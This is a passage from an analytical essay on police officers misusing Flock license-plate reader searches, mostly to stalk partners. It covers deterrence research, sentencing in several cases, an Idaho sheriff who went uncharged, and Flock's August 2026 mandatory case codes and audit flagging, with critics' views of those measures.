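Arrest figures can't measure deterrence, because an officer who decides not to search leaves nothing in the log. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime in general, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that a higher chance of getting caught deters people than that harsher punishment does.

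Langley has used similar reasoning to defend Flock's cameras. He told TechCrunch in October that people who commit crimes should have a "higher probability" of being held accountable, according to Slashdot's *Flock CEO Defends Surveillance Tech Amid National Backlash* (2026). That principle should apply to police officers too, but an officer has little reason to expect consequences from a log that nobody reads, even if it is permanent.

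The general research may not fit these officers well. A jealous officer searching for his ex may not weigh the risks, and Cristian Morales ran his searches in Menasha even though he knew they were wrong. But officers can lose their careers and police certification over misuse, so they have more to fear than many other offenders. The threat of an audit probably deters officers who are curious about someone more than those who are obsessed.

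Researchers could test whether audits deter misuse by comparing departments that begin monthly audits at different times. If they do, repeated searches for one plate without a case code should fall in each department soon after it announces the audits, and stay about the same in departments that haven't started. A drop could also mean officers are entering false codes, so the researchers would need to check some codes against case files.

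### How courts have punished misuse

Courts have imposed very different punishments, and the number of searches does little to explain them.

| Officer | Known searches | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Vanny, California | Not published | Convicted on 10 charges; six years in prison | The Washington Post |
| Michael McSherry, Pennsylvania | Not published | Pleaded guilty; about 11 months in jail | The Washington Post |
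| Cristian Morales, Wisconsin | 7 | Pleaded no contest; six months in jail and three years of probation | TMJ4 |
| Jarmarus Brown, Florida | At least 108 | Pleaded no contest; five years of probation and a $618 fine | The Washington Post |
| Josue Ayala, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 | One year of probation | News From The States |
| George Oppedyk, Idaho | More than 700 | Not charged | East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife's vehicle* |

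The officer's other conduct seems to matter more. Vanny's case involved months of stalking and a hidden camera, and McSherry, whose plate reader came from one of Flock's competitors, also pleaded guilty to stalking. Morales and Ayala committed their offenses in the same state, yet Morales received the heavier sentence for far fewer searches. A police affidavit alleged that he used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic, and that he then tried to get her medical records.

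Some officers lose only their jobs. A Wisconsin sheriff's deputy told the Post that a fellow deputy she had been involved with searched for her plate 16 times in one day. He lost his job after his department investigated, but prosecutors had not charged him, and she said the lack of punishment made it harder to move on.

Georgia's law, one of at least eight that make plate-reader misuse a crime, took effect in July 2018. Georgia Code's *Prohibition on Law Enforcement Retaining License Plate Data* (2022) covers anyone who knowingly requests, uses or obtains police plate data under false pretenses or for a purpose other than law enforcement. It also covers attempts, so an officer can break the law even if the search finds nothing.

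Georgia generally allows up to 12 months in jail and a $5,000 fine for this aggravated class of misdemeanor. Each offense counts separately, so prosecutors can bring several counts against one officer. They often add a felony charge of violating the oath of office, as in Albany. The attorney general also requires police to fingerprint anyone charged with the misdemeanor (Georgia Department of Law, 2018).

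### The sheriff in Jerome County, Idaho

George Oppedyk, the Idaho sheriff who repeatedly looked up his wife's car, faced no charges. Idaho law forbids personal use of plate-reader data and requires an audit every six months, but it does not make misuse a separate offense.

The log worked at first. In July 2025, four months after the county's cameras went live, the lieutenant in charge of the system noticed hundreds of searches by Oppedyk for one vehicle, all with the reason "test." The office rarely ran tests, and when it did, it normally used county vehicles on known routes. The lieutenant told the chief deputy, Gary Taylor, who reported Oppedyk, his boss, to the attorney general.

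Detection did not stop Sheriff Oppedyk, and logs obtained by the television station KMVT show more than 700 searches between early July and mid-September. The attorney general's office declined to prosecute in February 2026. It counted about 152 searches in one month, which Oppedyk had said were reliability checks before a contract decision.

A law like Georgia's would have given prosecutors a specific offense to charge, but they would still have had to prove why Oppedyk ran the searches. Georgia defines a law enforcement purpose as "the investigation of an offense or activity initiated by a law enforcement agency." A sheriff might argue that testing his own cameras counts as such an activity. A rule that allowed tests only on county vehicles would have been much easier to enforce.

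The police in neighboring Twin Falls, whose cameras Oppedyk had also searched, imposed the quickest penalty. Taylor had to wait for the state investigation to end before telling them, and told them on February 18. Their chief, Matthew Hicks, then cut off the whole sheriff's office's access to the cameras. He restored it 48 hours later, after the office had removed Oppedyk from the system, adopted a policy it had lacked and handed over its last two audits.

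Taylor, who is now sheriff, asked the Post what would deter others if Oppedyk faced no consequences. He wants state legislators to set clearer rules and stronger penalties, according to East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff cancels Flock camera contract, redirects funds to deputy salaries*. He also decided not to renew the county's contract for its eight Flock cameras and will put the $24,000 a year toward his employees' pay.

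## Flock's August 2026 admission and what it made mandatory

Flock runs the software that all its customers use, so it could have required case codes and Audit Assistance as soon as it built them. It left both optional until August 2026 because its chief executive, Garrett Langley, thought the choice belonged to police departments and local governments.

### How Langley's position changed

The company had defended this hands-off approach for years. *Building Better Communities with Flock Safety* (Ulevitch, Langley and McMahill, 2024) used the slogan "Provide tools, not takes," meaning that Flock would trust its customers to settle questions about local data and give them the means to do so. Langley told Forbes in 2025, "I don't think it's our job to police the police."

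After state agents arrested Michael Steffman, the police chief in Braselton, Georgia, that November, Langley cited the case to defend Flock's audit trail. He said police need tools, but "we should also hold them accountable to not break the law," according to Egypt Independent. The "we" could mean Flock or the public.

In an interview around the beginning of June 2026 with Proton, a company that sells private email, Langley said Flock was not in the business of "mandating to our customers what they use," and that city councils should push the police to turn on Audit Assistance. He also said it was Flock's job to make the product nearly impossible to misuse. Those positions are hard to reconcile, because the departments most prone to misuse could leave the safeguards off.

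Flock had already abandoned the hands-off approach to sharing plate data across state lines. It removed the setting that let agencies do so in California, Washington and Virginia, where state laws restrict the practice. Langley told Proton that "we misunderstood our obligation to our customers" by letting them make the mistake of sharing such data.

By the end of July, Langley was calling misuse a problem. Feder (2026), in *Flock’s CEO Admits Police Abuse ‘Is a Problem.’ Then Defends His Company*, reported that Langley wanted to get abuse "down to zero" and considered it very rare relative to the million cases he said Flock had helped solve in a year. Feder, a car journalist whom police had wrongly stopped because of Flock alerts, noted that Langley did not describe any further safeguards. Days later, The Washington Post published its investigation, in which Langley called misuse inevitable.

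Langley apologized on August 13 and announced the new requirements, according to CBS News' *Flock CEO apologizes for cases where surveillance technology was abused* (2026). He said conversations at city council meetings and elsewhere had changed his mind. The timing suggests that bad publicity and lost business mattered too. Since January, more than 50 agencies or communities had canceled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or switched off their cameras, according to a count by the opposition group DeFlock cited in Stateline (Watford, 2026).

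### What he admitted and what he did not

When Langley told The Verge "We got this one wrong," he was referring only to the decision to leave case codes optional. He called requiring them "such an obvious way to curb abuse." He also said it had taken him "maybe longer than it should have" to realize how much impact the company has. *Flock tightens guardrails* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes him as saying that communities expected more of Flock "than maybe even I was holding us to."

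Langley's written announcement to customers that day contained no apology. He wrote that Flock was "not perfect" and described the changes as a continuation of its existing commitments. A section headed "Why Now?" cited solved crimes, missing people and stolen cars, but not the officers who had stalked women.

He also did not accept that the audit log had failed. He told The Washington Post that "Flock actually found cops that abused their power" and that he wanted to find all of them. He had made a stronger claim to Feder, saying that all the cases in the news came about "because our system is flagging" odd behavior.

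That is wrong for many of the best-known cases. Audit Assistance launched in April 2026, five months after state agents arrested Steffman and two months after a California judge sentenced Alexander Vanny to prison. Marci Bakely found Steffman's searches on a website that Flock had tried to get taken down. The software does deserve credit in Savannah and Bibb County, Georgia, where the authorities said it had flagged the searches.

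Langley also predicted to The Verge that "you are going to see more officers fired and more officers arrested" once every agency has the tool. He is probably right, so a rise in arrests in 2027 would not by itself show that misuse was growing.

Bakely told The Washington Post that she hoped the changes would curb abuse but worried they were mostly a "temporary Band-Aid" to protect the company from criticism. She said Flock had known that things like this would happen and acted only once the public found out. Langley had acknowledged to Proton that Flock knew nine years earlier that misuse was a risk, and said it built its audit logs for that reason.

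Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina who is working on a study related to Flock, told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen "curiosity searches," because officers had misused earlier systems, including the FBI's criminal justice databases, in the same way.

### The measures and where they stand

Some of the changes that Langley announced on August 13 are requirements, while others only change a default or add an option.

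| Measure | Before | Now | Deadline | Who can bypass it | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Assistance | Optional since April 2026 | Becoming required for police | End of 2026 | No exception announced | Deadline still ahead |
| Proactive lockout | Did not exist | Promised for users whose activity meets Flock's criteria | None given | An administrator can restore access | No confirmation that it is running |
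| Case codes | Optional since July 2025 | Becoming required for police | End of 2026 | Agencies, in emergencies | Deadline still ahead |
| Multi-factor login | Optional | Required for all users | Start of August 2026 | No exception announced | In force |
| Seven-day retention | 30-day default | Default for new police customers | None | Any agency, within state law | In force for new customers |
| Evidence Mode | Did not exist | Option, free with seven-day retention | "Coming weeks" | Not applicable | No confirmation of release |
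| Offense filtering | Sharing generally covered every offense | Option | None | Not applicable | Announced as available to police; promised to businesses |

Multi-factor login and the new retention default are the only two changes clearly in force. Neither does much to stop an officer who uses his own account to search for his former wife every few days. The two requirements that would affect him most, Audit Assistance and case codes, are due by the end of December.

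In August, about two-thirds of Flock's 7,000 police agencies, or some 4,600, had not turned on Audit Assistance. Flock does not appear to have published a newer figure. It could presumably switch the tool on for everyone at once, so it may still meet the deadline easily, but getting 4,600 administrators to read the flags will take longer.

Voluntary adoption seems to have stalled before the announcement. Langley told Proton around the start of June that more than a third of customers had turned the tool on, and he gave the same share in mid-August. Both figures are rough, but he seems to have been right to stop waiting for departments to volunteer.

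Accounts differ on who can bypass the case-code requirement in an emergency. Langley wrote that "agencies" may, Watford reported that officers can, and The Verge reported that an administrator can. If an administrator must approve each bypass, an officer who falsely claims an emergency can't see any results without a second person's consent. If officers can bypass the requirement themselves, the measure can only expose the search after the officer has seen where the car has been. Flock should settle who can use the bypass before the deadline.

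The Washington Post reported that Flock's evidence policy also lets agencies extend retention from seven days to as much as a year with prior approval from an elected official or governing body. EFF pointed out that Flock has sometimes charged customers for longer retention, so some cities may keep the new default to avoid paying more.

The requirements for case codes and Audit Assistance cover only the police. Businesses and homeowners' associations also buy Flock's cameras, often with less oversight, as Capelouto noted. A volunteer, for example, will not need a case code to look up a neighbor's car on the association's cameras.

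Flock is trying to finish this work with fewer employees. On December 2 it cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs, according to ABC News. Cox obtained the internal email for *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff* (2026). In it, Langley and the company's head of personnel called the past year Flock's most challenging. Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* lists "responsible LPR" (license-plate readers) among the areas the company would now focus on. It is unclear whether the layoffs affected employees who help agencies adopt the new safeguards.

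### The Bishop Fox security review

Langley had also promised that in September Flock would publish a summary of an outside security review and of the fixes it had made. Flock had announced in February that it was hiring the security firm Bishop Fox for the review (Flock Safety, 2026). It published the summary, *Flock Security Testing 2026* (Flock Safety, 2026), on September 22. The summary reported that Flock had fixed the critical and high-severity findings and that the fixes had been independently verified.

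*Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* (van Pelt, 2026) reports two critical and seven high-severity findings. Only customers can get the full report. Van Pelt considers this a breach of Flock's earlier pledge to communicate the findings transparently, though Langley had promised only a summary in August.

On the day Flock published the summary, a website appeared with the locations of its customers' devices. Flock told customers that someone had used an exposed access key to take the data from an outside mapping service in late 2025. It alleged that this was the same person who had reported the key to Flock that November. Flock said it had fixed the problem by December 2025 and had seen no sign at the time that anyone had taken data. It also said that no plate images or video had leaked.

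The summary said that nobody outside Flock had accessed customer data "as a result of this testing." That can be true even though someone had taken customer data by another route. Van Pelt argues that Flock either failed to notice the earlier breach or knew about it and kept quiet. Flock told customers that it learned of the breach only when the website appeared, which would mean it had missed the breach for most of a year.

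Even a flawless security review would reveal little about the risk of stalking, because security testers look for ways to break into a system, and Steffman had a valid account.

### Who should have acted

Langley told the Post that he had hoped state and local lawmakers would make the optional safeguards mandatory. That is a reasonable explanation for leaving the case code requirement optional, since Flock began offering it in July 2025 and legislatures had the whole 2026 session to act. The explanation is weak for Audit Assistance, which had existed for less than four months. Watford noted that more state legislatures will not be back in session until 2027.

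There is a serious argument for his reluctance, since voters can remove a mayor or a sheriff but not Flock's chief executive. Langley told the BBC, in remarks that EFF quoted, that as the head of a private company he had not known whether "I should be making these decisions." EFF, one of Flock's harshest critics, agrees that companies should not decide how much privacy people get. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project called it "completely backward" to rely on one company for safeguards that should be standard everywhere.

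But Flock was making these decisions anyway, because when it shipped a safeguard switched off, it chose the setting most of its customers would end up with. Isaacs is right that Flock could have built the case-code requirement into the system from the start. That would not have overruled any elected official, and a legislature that disliked the rule could have changed it.

A law could still hold Flock to its rules and extend similar ones to its competitors, which Flock can't do itself. EFF asked what would stop the company from reversing course, and at present it is mainly public pressure. Flock's rules also apply only to its own customers. Cox reported that some cities that dropped Flock have moved to other plate-reader vendors. Officers in Pennsylvania and Kansas allegedly tracked their wives with competitors' equipment. Langley told The Verge that he wants legislation partly so that his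 competitors have to adopt similar safeguards. He has an obvious commercial interest in that, but drivers would benefit too.

A bipartisan group of Pennsylvania lawmakers announced plans in August for a bill that would require documented search reasons and audit trails, according to Watford. It would also create civil penalties and let people harmed by misuse sue, so a victim like Bakely could go to court without waiting for a prosecutor to take the case. In Congress, one Republican proposal would restrict federal agencies' use of such surveillance technology, and another would bar state and local police from buying plate readers with federal money, but neither would set rules for how local officers search.

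Civil-liberties lawyers mostly think the August package misses the main problem. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice told Rankin and Lauer that it was "window dressing" from a company in "panic mode." His colleague Michael Soyfer complained in an institute statement that the word "warrant" never appeared in Flock's proposals. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, called the changes "better than the opposite," but he also wants judges to control access.

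Frommer is right that the retention change leaves the decision with the police. He is less fair when he says Flock merely suggests audits, because every police customer will have to turn on the flagging software. His objection is stronger when applied to the review of those flags, since Flock has not explained what happens if an administrator dismisses them all without looking.

Police leaders seem to accept the changes, though the main evidence is Langley's account. He told the Post that he had previewed them to 100 police chiefs in a week and that all were supportive. Those chiefs represent fewer than 2% of Flock's police customers, and Langley probably did not choose the company's strongest critics.

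Chuck Wexler, who runs the Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington think tank, told Rankin and Lauer that a balance between privacy and fighting crime is "more likely to come from department policy than company changes." Departments have the case files and duty rosters needed to check whether an officer's stated reason for a search is true, which Flock lacks. But most departments had left a free tool for finding misuse switched off, so leaving the matter to them alone would be unwise.

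### Whether Flock would drop a police department

Flock's rules will matter more if departments that ignore them risk losing the service. Flock's contracts allow it to suspend a customer or a single user, and since August 21 its standard terms have required only reasonable suspicion of misuse to do so. Langley told Proton that the contracts run for a year at a time, so Flock could presumably also decline to renew one.

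Langley said at a technology conference in San Francisco on October 14 that Flock has never dropped a customer over misuse (Constantin, 2026, *Flock’s CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse*). He added that Flock would "fire" a customer that knowingly broke the law.

Flock's threshold for cutting off an agency appears to be very high. When Proton asked in the earlier interview how many police contracts Flock had suspended or terminated over widespread abuse, Langley would not give a number. Asked what would make him cut off an agency, he described an entire department found guilty of abuse. He expected the state or federal government to step in first and doubted he would ever face the decision.

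His main reason is that ending a contract punishes the wrong people. He argued that if a few officers misuse the system, their town should not lose a tool that finds abducted children. On stage in October, he gave the example of two officers caught out of fifty, or 4%. The share was similar in Hall County, Georgia, where up to six of the 124 people with access left amid investigations.

The argument is persuasive when the offenders are junior officers and their chief deals with them, but much weaker when the chief is the suspect. Langley's test is whether the customer "knowingly" broke the law, and in Braselton the man accused of stalking ran the department that was Flock's customer.

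Flock could also penalize a department without ending its contract, by blocking it from searching other agencies' cameras until someone outside the department had reviewed its searches. The town's own cameras would keep working, which would answer most of Langley's objection. The police in Twin Falls, Idaho, used a similar penalty when they cut off the neighboring sheriff's office over George Oppedyk's searches, and the office made changes within 48 hours. Flock cut off 47 agencies from Illinois cameras in 2025, so it has the technical means to do the same nationally.
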